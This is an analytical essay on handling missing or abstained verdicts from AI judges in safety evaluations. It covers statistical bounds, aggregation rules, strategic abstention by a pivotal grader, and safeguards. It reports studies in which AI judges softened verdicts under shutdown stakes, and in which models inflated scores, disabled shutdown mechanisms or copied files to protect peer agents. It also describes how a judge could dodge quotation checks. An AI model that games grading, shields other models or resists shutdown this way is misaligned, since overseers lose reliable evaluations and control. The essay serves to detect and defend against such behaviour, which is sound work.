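An evaluator can calculate how much the missing verdicts could matter without knowing why they are missing. Suppose a judge grades 850 of a model's 1,000 outputs, flags 51 of them as harmful and declines the other 150. The flag rate among the graded outputs is 6.0 percent. The rate for all outputs is

(1 − m) · g + m · u,

where m is the share of outputs the judge declined, g is the flag rate among the graded outputs, and u is the unknown share of declined outputs that deserve a flag.

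| Share of the declined outputs that deserve a flag | Total deserving a flag | True flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 5.1% |
| 6%, as among the graded outputs | 60 | 6.0% |
| 19.3% | 80 | 8.0% |
| 40% | 111 | 11.1% |
| All | 201 | 20.1% |

The top and bottom rows are the worst-case bounds. Now suppose the judge grades every output of a second model and flags 8.0 percent, which looks worse than the first model's 6.0 percent. If 40 percent of the first model's declined outputs deserve a flag, its true rate is 11.1 percent and the second model is better. The second model is better whenever more than 29 of the 150 declined outputs deserve a flag. That proportion is about three times the flag rate among the first model's graded outputs, which is quite possible if the judge declined the others because they were alarming.

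The distance between the bounds equals the share of missing verdicts, here 15 percentage points. Testing more outputs won't narrow it if the judge keeps declining to grade 15 percent of them. The bounds hold whatever the reason for the missing verdicts, even if a grader withholds them deliberately. They assume that the verdicts the judge gave are correct, and they don't include the sampling error that comes from testing a limited number of prompts.

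The same method shows how little we can learn from the Portuguese safety average. On the four questions that the judge scored, the Manacá model averaged 9.00 and a competitor, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. Each missing score could be anything from 1 to 10. Over all six questions, Manacá's average could therefore be between 6.33 and 9.33, and Tucano2-qwen's between 6.83 and 9.83, so either model could be ahead. Menezes and colleagues base their main claim about safety on a separate test with 218 prompts, which did not use these scores.

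Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate that Sonnet's verdicts on the COVID-19 task under the two wordings could have agreed on 48.6 to 74.6 percent of pairs. They publish this range because any single figure would depend on an assumption that nobody can check.

Losing even a few verdicts matters if the claimed difference is small. In Yorke's study, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini changed the average score by only 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The 15 lost prompts are 3 percent of the total, so the average for all 500 prompts could vary by up to 3 points depending on their verdicts.

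### What to do about a missing verdict

The table applies several remedies to the same 150 declined outputs. The results for the second judge and for similar outputs are hypothetical.

| Remedy | Reported flag rate | What the evaluator assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the declined outputs | 6.0% | They deserve flags as often as the graded ones |
| Count silence as safe | 5.1% | None of them deserves a flag |
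| Count silence as harmful | 20.1% | All of them deserve a flag |
| Ask a second judge, which flags 48, clears 72 and declines 30 | 9.9% to 12.9% | Both judges apply the same standard |
| Impute from graded outputs on the same topics, with a flag rate of 24% | 8.7% | Refusals are random within each topic |
| Report the bounds | 5.1% to 20.1% | Nothing about the declined outputs |

Dropping outputs is convenient, and UK AISI's Inspect does it when no grade wins a majority. But if the judge declines different prompts for different models, the models are scored on different sets of prompts. The evaluator can avoid this by dropping a prompt for every model if any verdict on it is missing, as Yorke did. Bellibatlu and colleagues made a similar check on the 187 COVID-19 items that all three Claude judges had answered, and their estimates changed by less than 0.01. Restricting the comparison in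 this way makes it fair, but excludes any item that a judge declined to grade as too sensitive.

If a missing verdict counts as safe, a model can appear to improve because its judge has become more cautious. For example, if an update leads the judge to refuse to grade half of the outputs it used to flag, the reported rate of harmful outputs halves even though the tested model hasn't changed. Counting missing verdicts as harmful avoids this risk and may suit a decision about whether to release a model, but it penalizes the model for useful answers on sensitive subjects. Sonnet refused to compare passages about COVID-19, and few people would call those passages harmful.

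A substitute judge can recover many verdicts, since Haiku refused none of the requests that Sonnet refused. But judges often disagree about individual outputs. Yorke found that replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini changed the outcome on 38.3 percent of prompts, whereas running GPT-4.1 again changed about 19 percent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, 35.0 percent of outcomes changed and the average score fell by nearly 4 points. The substitute should therefore also grade some of the outputs that the original judge graded, so the evaluator can compare their standards. Rewording the request takes less work but may recover little. In the COVID-19 task, Sonnet refused one wording but not the other in only 11 of the 130 pairs, on the reading of those pairs given above.

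Imputing a missing verdict means filling it in with a prediction, usually based on similar outputs. This is better than dropping the output if refusals depend mainly on topic, but no better if the judge refuses the worst outputs within each topic. Imputation also makes the data look more complete than they are. Kohli's pseudo-random labels did no harm because he needed so few, but coin tosses for 150 of 1,000 outputs would add about 75 flags and raise the reported rate to 12.6 percent.

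The most informative remedy is often to have people grade a random sample of the declined outputs. Suppose they grade 30 of the 150 and flag 12. With 95 percent confidence, between 23 and 59 percent of all the declined outputs deserve a flag, which puts the model's overall rate between 8.5 and 14.0 percent. That entire range is above the second model's 8.0 percent, so 30 human verdicts are enough to settle which model did worse on these prompts. This works only if the human graders rarely abstain themselves.

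### When evaluators exclude judges on purpose

Some evaluators remove verdicts to prevent a conflict of interest. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 26 AI models interview a simulated legal client and analyze the case. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the results, but no judge grades a model from its own developer. The final score is the median if all three judges take part and the mean if only two do.

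Suppose the three judges would score an answer 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, for a median of 0.60. If the judge giving 0.90 is recused, the mean of the other two scores is 0.55. If the judge giving 0.50 is recused instead, the mean is 0.75. The median of three limits the influence of one unusual score, but the mean of two gives that score half the weight.

Such differences could cancel out over many cases, but a judge that is consistently stricter than the others would affect whole groups of models. Suppose all the models are equally good, and GPT-5.1 always gives a score of 0.40, Claude 0.50 and Gemini 0.52.

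| Developer of the tested model | Judges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Claude, Gemini | 0.51 |
| Anthropic | GPT-5.1, Gemini | 0.46 |
| Google | GPT-5.1, Claude | 0.45 |
| Any other | All three | 0.50 |

OpenAI's model gains because the strictest judge never grades it. The differences in this invented example, of up to 0.06, are large enough to matter in the actual ranking on legal reasoning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.472, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.440 and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview scored 0.435. GPT-5.5 scored 0.562, so its lead is safer.

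Recusals are easier to correct for than refusals because the evaluator knows what causes them. All three judges graded the 18 models from other developers, so an evaluator could use those scores to measure how strict each judge is and adjust their other scores. Comparing an OpenAI model with an Anthropic model on Gemini's scores alone would also be fair, but it would lose the benefits of a panel. Recusal is probably still worthwhile, because most models graded their own answers leniently in the study of German medical questions.

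### Refusals treated as bad scores

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes scoring programs that record a fixed fallback score, such as 0, when a judge refuses or gives an unreadable answer. If two judges give an output 3 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 4 and a third refuses, recording the refusal as 0 lowers the mean from 3.5 to 2.3, although neither judge who assessed the output gave it a low score.

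Acharya and colleagues treat such fallbacks as corrupted scores, together with other failures such as a judge that gives everything top marks. In their model, each judge gives a score that is right on average with probability 1 − α, and a corrupted score with probability α. If α is the same for all judges, the panel's mean is off by an average of

α · (c − y),

where y is the true score and c is the average corrupted score. With a true score of 3, refusals recorded as 0 and α at 10 percent, the mean is 0.3 too low on average. Adding judges does not help, because the new ones bring the same error with them.

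They also prove that this error has no upper limit if the software accepts scores outside the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, a check that rejects such scores keeps the average error below 4α.

The RoPoLL method replaces the mean with the geometric median. When each judge scores several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, its scores can be plotted as a point. The geometric median is the location with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. To find it, a program starts at the mean, weights each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, and takes the weighted average, repeating this until the estimate stops moving. If two judges give an output (3, 3) and (4, 3), and the software records a third judge's refusal as (0, 0), the mean is (2.3, 2), but the geometric median is (3, 3). When each judge gives only one score, the geometric median is the ordinary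 median. The method can tolerate corrupted scores from fewer than half of the judges, or one judge on a panel of three.

Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three judges, drawn from 13 openly available models, on three public datasets. The judges failed to give a readable score on an average of 0.6 percent of outputs in one dataset and 3.4 percent in another, where the smallest model failed on 33 percent. To study higher failure rates, they replaced up to half of the scores with corrupted ones.

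| Corruption | Error of the geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|
| Values far outside the scale | 10 to 1,000 times smaller |
| Each quality set at random to the lowest or highest score | About 19% smaller for one panel, with 30% of scores corrupted |
| All scores set to 0 | Little difference |
| None | At most 6.4% larger |

The method's largest gains came from impossible values, which a range check would catch. It gained little when all scores were set to 0, which is the closest match to a refusal.

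A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the true score is 3, each of three judges gives that score unless it refuses, and refusals are independent. The table shows the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight.

| Refusal rate of each judge | Mean, refusals as 0 | Median, refusals as 0 | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0 |
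| 10% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 1.39 | 0 |

The median is robust to a single refusal but falls to 0 when at least two of the three judges refuse. At a refusal rate of 30 percent, this happens for 22 percent of outputs, and the median then does worse than the mean. If the evaluator removes the refusals, the panel gives the right score whenever at least one judge answers, which is 97 percent of the time even at the highest rate. In practice, judges may refuse the same outputs, which would make double and triple refusals more common than in this calculation.

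An evaluator who can recognize a refusal should therefore record it as missing rather than as a low score. The geometric median is more useful against failures that look like genuine scores, such as scores from a judge that has misread the scale.

### What a report should state

Readers can interpret a panel's score only if they can see how much of the test it covers and what the evaluator did about the rest. A report should give:

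- the number of outputs the evaluator submitted for grading and the number that received a result, for each model and each category;
- the number of refusals, unreadable answers, technical failures, chosen abstentions and recusals, separately for each judge;
- the rule for merging verdicts, including how it counts a missing verdict, how many verdicts it requires and how it breaks ties;
- the number of results that rest on the full panel and the number that rest on fewer judges;
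- any retries, changes of wording, substitute judges or imputed verdicts;
- the exact version of each judge and its instructions;
- the worst-case bounds, at least for the main results and for any comparison between models.

For the example with 150 declined outputs, two sentences would prevent a misreading: "The judge flagged 51 of the 850 outputs it graded (6.0 percent) and declined to grade another 150. The rate for all 1,000 outputs is between 5.1 and 20.1 percent."

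A total of two refusals per model would not show that the judge always refused to score the same two safety questions. Menezes and colleagues therefore recommend recording the judge's refusal rate for each item. If the evaluator also publishes every judge's verdict or reason for abstaining on every output, readers can recalculate the score under a different rule.

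## Strategic abstention by a pivotal grader in a safety evaluation

Worst-case bounds show how far missing verdicts could move a score, but not how much one grader could influence the result by abstaining strategically. Suppose one of five graders abstains to help a harmful output pass, perhaps because its developer also built the tested model. The other four are honest and independent, and each flags a harmful output with probability 0.7. The strategic grader's abstention withholds information from the panel, whereas uninformed voters in the theoretical models abstain to leave the decision to people who know more.

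### What silence does under each rule

If the fifth grader abstains, the other four decide. They cast three or four flags with probability 0.652, split evenly with probability 0.265, and cast one flag or none with probability 0.084. The table's majority rules differ only in how they treat an even split, and its figures are the panel's chances of catching a harmful output.

| Rule | All five honest | One always abstains | One always says "safe" |
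|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of three out of five | 83.7% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Majority of verdicts cast, coin toss for ties | 83.7% | 78.4% | 65.2% |
| Majority of verdicts cast, ties count as harmful | 83.7% | 91.6% | 65.2% |
| Single flag | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Unanimity needed for "harmful", silence ignored | 16.8% | 24.0% | 0% |

Under the fixed threshold, abstaining does as much damage as a false "safe" verdict. If a coin toss breaks ties, it does less than a third as much damage. If ties count as harmful, abstaining backfires because the panel needs two flags instead of three.

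Under that last rule, if each grader wrongly flags 10 percent of safe outputs, one grader that always abstains raises the panel's false alarm rate from 0.9 to 5.2 percent. Among 1,000 outputs, 50 of them harmful, the panel would catch about four more harmful outputs but wrongly flag about 42 more safe ones. A grader could therefore use this rule to discredit the evaluation by always abstaining.

A grader can reduce detection further by abstaining only when it recognizes harm and otherwise saying "safe". Under the coin-toss rule, detection then falls to 74.4 percent, compared with 78.4 percent if the grader always abstains. If ties count as harmful, detection stays at 83.7 percent and false alarms at 0.9 percent, the same as with an honest grader, because a single abstention then has the same effect as a "harmful" verdict.

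### How often one grader decides the result

The fifth grader is pivotal only when the other four split evenly, which happens for 26.5 percent of harmful outputs. When it recognizes the harm and honestly flags it, the detection rate is 91.6 percent. If it abstains instead under the fixed threshold, the rate falls to 65.2 percent, and the even splits account for the whole difference.

A single grader is more likely to be pivotal on a small panel. On a panel of three, the other two graders split on 42 percent of harmful outputs, while on a panel of nine, the other eight split evenly on 13.6 percent. Even splits are also more likely when the harm is subtle. If each of the four honest graders on a panel of five has a 50 percent chance of spotting it, they split evenly 37.5 percent of the time.

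Shared errors, by contrast, give the strategic grader fewer chances to decide the result, because graders who make the same mistakes seldom divide evenly. If the four honest graders' errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's nine judges, they would split evenly about 15 percent of the time under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated votes. But the panel would also be less reliable, even without strategic abstention.

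### Silence under a quorum

Suppose a result is void unless at least four of the five graders give verdicts, and four of them each respond independently with probability 0.9. If the fifth grader always responds, 5.2 percent of results are void. If the fifth never responds, every result needs verdicts from all four of the others, and 34.4 percent are void.

The strategic grader does not have to abstain every time. If it withholds its verdict only when it thinks an output is harmful, and it mistakes 10 percent of safe outputs for harmful ones, then 25.6 percent of harmful outputs and 8.1 percent of safe ones end up without a result. If 10 percent of all outputs are harmful, only 8.3 percent of the outputs with a result are harmful. An evaluator who drops void results would therefore report too low a rate of harmful outputs, even if the panel judged every remaining output correctly.

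A quorum also makes abstaining more damaging than a false "safe" verdict. When a majority of the verdicts cast decides and a coin toss breaks ties, the panel catches 85.7 percent of the harmful outputs that the fifth grader recognizes if that grader flags them, 59.2 percent if it falsely says "safe", and 51.4 percent if it abstains. But most of the outputs that escape through abstention have no result, so the evaluator knows which ones to send to new graders. The evaluator can't distinguish outputs that pass because of a false "safe" verdict from those that are actually safe.

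### Abstaining compared with a false verdict

When no quorum is required, a grader that cares only about the result of a two-way majority vote never does better by abstaining than by voting for the result it wants. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) makes a related point about ratings on a scale. If the panel takes the median, a rater who wants the median close to some value does best by reporting that value. This removes the reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't stop a grader from reporting a preferred score that differs from the one its evidence supports.

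Strategic abstention is harder to detect than a false verdict. Suppose an evaluator plants ten outputs known to be harmful among the real ones. An honest grader that spots each with probability 0.7 would call all ten safe about six times in a million, so a grader that does so is almost certainly dishonest or incompetent. Abstaining on four of the ten would be very little evidence of either. Some physicians in the German clinical study abstained on a large share of the hardest questions, and no one suspects them of doing so strategically.

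Abstentions by AI judges are even harder to interpret. Philipp and colleagues found no consistent link between these abstentions and the difficulty of the question, so an evaluator can't conclude that an AI judge had a hidden reason for abstaining just because the output was easy.

Removing the "cannot assess" option would not prevent strategic abstention, since a grader could return an answer that the software can't read. Checks on evidence can also give a grader a way to abstain. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, used three AI judges to decide whether attacks on coding agents had succeeded. Because weak judges sometimes invent quotations, the software discards a "success" verdict unless at least one quoted line appears in the transcript. This is a sensible check against false alarms, but a judge that wanted an attack to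 go unnoticed could vote "success" with a slightly altered quotation. The software would then discard the verdict, even though the judge would appear to have flagged the attack honestly.

### Judges told what their verdicts will cause

An AI judge might acquire a motive to grade strategically if it learns what its verdict will do. In *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), three AI judges labeled 1,520 replies, ranging from plainly safe to plainly harmful, as "safe" or "unsafe". Each judge assessed the same replies under four system prompts. One was neutral. The others added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

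The effects were largest for subtly harmful replies. The table shows the share of these replies that each judge flagged on HarmBench, a set of prompts that ask for harmful help.

| Judge | Neutral | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

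A shift of this kind could do more harm than one grader abstaining, because it can affect every grader on the panel. If five independent graders each flagged 33.1 percent of such replies, a majority would flag 21 percent of them. If each grader flagged 23.3 percent, a majority would flag only 9 percent.

The effect was weaker elsewhere. On WildGuard, a second safety benchmark, Qwen never flagged fewer of the subtly harmful replies when told the stakes. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two safety benchmarks, but the averages in their detailed tables are only 0.3 to 2.6 points. They count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, including some with no change. In the detailed tables, the flag rate fell in 46, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. The comparisons are also not independent, because each neutral result is the baseline for three of them.

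It is unclear whether the judges were protecting the tested model. Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of deployment to make judges stricter, and they treat the leniency they found as a paradox. The result fits a motive to protect the tested model, since a judge that favored it would be lenient under all three prompts, but it also fits a general reaction to a longer and more urgent prompt. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the neutral prompt contained no extra sentence.

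The judges had no option to abstain, so the experiment measured softer verdicts rather than abstention. Gupta and colleagues state that their software extracted a verdict from every response, but for DeepSeek-R1 on WildGuard, their tables cover only 129 to 140 of the 150 replies of each type. The gaps would be directly relevant to strategic abstention if verdicts went missing more often when the stakes were high, but the tables don't show what caused them.

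### Judges that protect other AI systems

In other experiments, AI models have refused to grade because of the consequences of a low grade. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where following instructions would lead to another AI system's shutdown. In one scenario, a model scores 20 outputs that are designed to fail. They come from another AI agent, which will be retired if its score is below a threshold. In another scenario, the model grades a year of financial results from A to C. Consistent losses call for a C, which triggers the other system's shutdown.

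Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt didn't mention protecting the other agent (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). The models learned from files or a memory summary that they had worked with that agent, and how well it had gone. All eight models showed some protective behavior, such as inflating scores or disabling the shutdown mechanism, and the behavior was stronger toward agents that had been cooperative.

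*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the models, reproduced the direction of the effect in most scenarios, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, instead refused the task on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical. The experimenters recorded these refusals separately because such refusals could interfere with human oversight. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Rundong Yang also gave four models shutdown decisions and sorted their behavior into three profiles, including "normative refusal".

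This is the closest evidence to strategic abstention by AI judges. The models withheld a verdict because of its consequences. On a panel with a fixed threshold, such a refusal would help the tested system as much as a false "safe" verdict. But these models refused openly instead of claiming to be unsure. They also graded alone, so the experiments can't show whether a model is more likely to refuse when its verdict would decide a divided panel.

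The motive may also be broader than loyalty to other AI systems. In the replication, the four models tested were about as protective of a human employee who would be fired after a low score as they were of the AI agent. A reluctance to harm whoever is under review would explain this, and it could affect human graders too.

### Whether AI voters can find a profitable vote

A grader with a motive to abstain strategically must also work out when its vote matters. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability. An AI model acts as one of five voters choosing among three to five options. It receives its assigned preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-break. A program tries every ballot the model could cast and records which ones would produce a winner the model prefers to the one a sincere vote would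 produce.

The test has 600 elections under five voting rules. In half of them, some insincere ballot would get the model a better result than a sincere one, and in the other half none would, so the test can distinguish skilled manipulation from indiscriminate lying. Four prompts respectively ask the model to vote sincerely, get the best winner it can, remember the value of honest voting, and act as an expert on voting.

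The paper reports no results from AI models, only reference points. A voter who picks a ballot at random gets a better winner in 22 percent of the elections where one is possible, and casts a pointless insincere ballot in 93 percent of the others. A model would have to do clearly better on both measures before anyone could conclude that it votes strategically.

The design would also need changes before it could test graders. Its only form of abstention is an empty ballot under approval voting, a rule that lets voters support as many options as they like. If a model returns an invalid ballot, the program scores the election as though the model had voted sincerely, so withholding a valid ballot has no effect. "Sincere" also means something different here, because these voters have preferences but no evidence about a right answer. With only two options, voting for the preferred one is always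 the best strategy. A test for graders would have to give the model evidence of harm and a reason to hide it.

### Judges who see what others think

Information about other graders would help a strategic judge recognize when it is pivotal. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) studied how judges react to seeing other people's answers to a question, rather than other judges' ratings. Four AI models answered 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, then answered again after seeing answers attributed to six named people. The six answers were all correct, all wrong or evenly mixed. Judges rated each model's second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the six answers and once with them.

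Showing a judge the six people's answers could change its rating of the same answer, but the direction of the change varied by judge. In Guerra and colleagues' statistical model for the benchmark TruthfulQA, showing Mistral-7B six correct answers multiplied its odds of giving a higher rating by about 1.9, and showing it six wrong ones divided them by the same amount. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini gave lower ratings when the six people were right and higher ratings when they were wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings barely changed.

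The judges were probably not acting strategically, since they had nothing to gain and could not abstain. But the results suggest that showing judges how the vote stands will change some verdicts in ways that are hard to predict.

### No direct test

No published experiment appears to have measured strategic abstention by human or AI graders in a safety evaluation. The experiments above cover softened verdicts, open refusals, a voting test without model results, and reactions to other people's answers. None of them lets a panel member abstain and also varies whether its verdict would decide the result. The laboratory experiments with students did vary this, but their voters all gained from a right answer. The real evaluations with missing verdicts don't provide a documented case either, as the refusals in them varied with the topic or the question.

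A direct test would be fairly simple. Experimenters would first have a judge grade outputs with known answers under a neutral prompt, and keep the harmful ones that it flags reliably. The judge would then grade these again as the fifth member of a panel, with a "cannot assess" option. Experimenters would randomly vary whether the prompt includes a statement that a "harmful" result leads to the tested model's shutdown, and whether it shows the other four graders agreeing or split two to two. A judge that abstains strategically would choose "cannot assess" more often when the stakes are high and the vote is tied, even though it had reliably flagged the same outputs before. About 140 outputs in each of two groups would usually be enough to detect a rise in abstentions from 5 to 15 percent. Testing whether high stakes and a tied vote have a joint effect would take more.

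### Independent verdicts

Until such tests exist, evaluators have to rely on safeguards, the easiest of which is to collect every verdict before any grader sees the others' verdicts. If 5 percent of outputs are harmful and the panel uses the fixed threshold, a strategic grader that can see the other verdicts needs to abstain only when they split evenly and it believes the output is harmful. This happens on 1.4 percent of outputs, a rate that looks like ordinary technical failure. A grader that can't see the other verdicts must abstain on every output it believes to be harmful, or 13 percent of outputs, to lower detection by the same amount.

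Evaluators can also leave the stakes and the merging rule out of the graders' instructions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* cites earlier research suggesting that voters have less incentive to manipulate when they lack full information about the other voters or the rule.

But if the harm is subtle, a grader may guess that the vote will be close. It may also recognize a safety evaluation from the content alone. Copies of one model could abstain on the same outputs without communicating, because they react alike. Isolation can also fail. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* points to the OpenAI agents that built an unsanctioned message board during their attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

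### Recusal set in advance

Before grading starts, an evaluator can decide which graders have a conflict of interest, so that no grader can choose to step aside after seeing a damaging output. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes an evaluation that, for this reason, picked a judge from a different model family than the tested models. The evaluator should also name a substitute in advance. Otherwise recusal leaves four graders, and detection under the fixed threshold falls to 65.2 percent, the same as if the grader had abstained strategically.

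Recusing graders by company leaves other motives in place. The models in the peer-preservation experiments protected agents they had worked with and human employees. Graders may also have a motive to make a rival do badly. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), twelve models graded one another's answers, and the ranking excluded the scores models gave themselves. The TruthfulQA results support this exclusion, since scores from other models had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for self-assigned scores. But Margalit and colleagues point out that a model can still improve its own rank through the scores it gives competitors. Where ties count as harmful, it could also do this by abstaining on a rival's safe outputs.

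Another approach is to hide which model produced each output. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes a way around this on public comparison sites. Someone who wants to promote a model enters prompts in a category where it usually does well, then votes honestly for the better answer. A grader could similarly abstain more often on topics where its favored model tends to produce harmful replies.

### Required reasons

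Evaluators can require a reason for every abstention, preferably one they can check, such as "The reply cites a document I can't open" rather than "I'm not sure." Requiring reasons only for abstentions makes abstaining more work, which discourages honest graders from admitting doubt, so evaluators should require reasons for verdicts as well.

A strategic grader can invent a plausible reason for abstaining, and the evidence is mixed on whether its private reasoning reveals the strategy. Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for words about retraining, shutdown, deployment or consequences, and report no matches in 4,560 judgments made with a warning about stakes. A keyword search can miss a paraphrase, but if the stakes did change the verdicts, the reasoning gave no obvious sign of it.

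*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* found the opposite in a different task, in which models copied another agent's files to save it from deletion. An AI classifier found that in 99 percent of the cases where Kimi K2.5 broke its instructions to do this, the model's reasoning both acknowledged the conflict and gave a justification. Reading the reasoning may therefore reveal a deliberate decision to withhold a verdict, but it can't rule out a bias that the model never puts into words.

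### Re-grading abstained outputs

Sending a random sample of abstained outputs to new graders works whatever the original grader's motive was. In the example where 5 percent of outputs are harmful and the strategic grader abstains on everything it believes to be harmful, 27 percent of its abstained outputs are harmful. If the evaluator re-grades 20 of them and the new graders are always right, they will find at least four harmful ones 83 percent of the time. If the abstentions were unrelated to harm, this would happen less than 2 percent of the time.

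A high share of harmful outputs among the abstentions doesn't prove bad intent, because an honest grader that declines to judge alarming content would produce the same pattern. Re-grading a sample of the abstained outputs can correct the overall rate of harmful outputs even if the grader's motive remains unknown. But a sample of 20 from 130 abstained outputs leaves 110 unexamined. If a single dangerous output would be reason enough to delay a release, the evaluator should re-grade all 130. Re-grading only abstained outputs also misses false "safe" verdicts, which a strategic grader might switch to once abstaining stops working. The evaluator can catch these by planting outputs whose correct verdicts are already known.

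### Comparing abstention rates

Finally, the evaluator can look for patterns in who abstains and when. This requires the item-by-item record of refusals that Menezes and colleagues recommend.

Suppose a grader abstains on 24 of 200 outputs from its own developer's model and 8 of 200 from a competitor's. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand. The evaluator should compare replies to the same prompts, because one model may simply face more sensitive questions. Even on the same prompts, a model that gives detailed answers about chemistry will cause more abstentions than one that declines, without any favoritism by the grader. With nine graders and five developers, there are 45 comparisons, and about two would pass the usual 5 percent test of significance by luck. Comparing abstention rates between developers would also miss a grader that shields every developer's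 model equally.

Comparing a grader's abstention rates in close and lopsided votes fits the definition of a pivotal grader more closely, but it can mislead the evaluator because hard outputs can cause both close votes and honest abstentions. Suppose half of the harmful outputs are easy and half are hard, and each of four graders independently flags an easy one with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.5. An honest fifth grader abstains on 2 percent of the easy outputs and 20 percent of the hard ones. It will abstain on 18 percent of the outputs on which the others split evenly and 9 percent of the rest, even though it knows nothing about their votes.

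The evaluator can account for this by checking how often other graders abstained on the same outputs. If one grader abstains in close votes much more often than others who found the same outputs equally difficult, the evaluator should start by re-grading the outputs on which it abstained. But if several graders share a motive to abstain, their rates will rise together and none will stand out.
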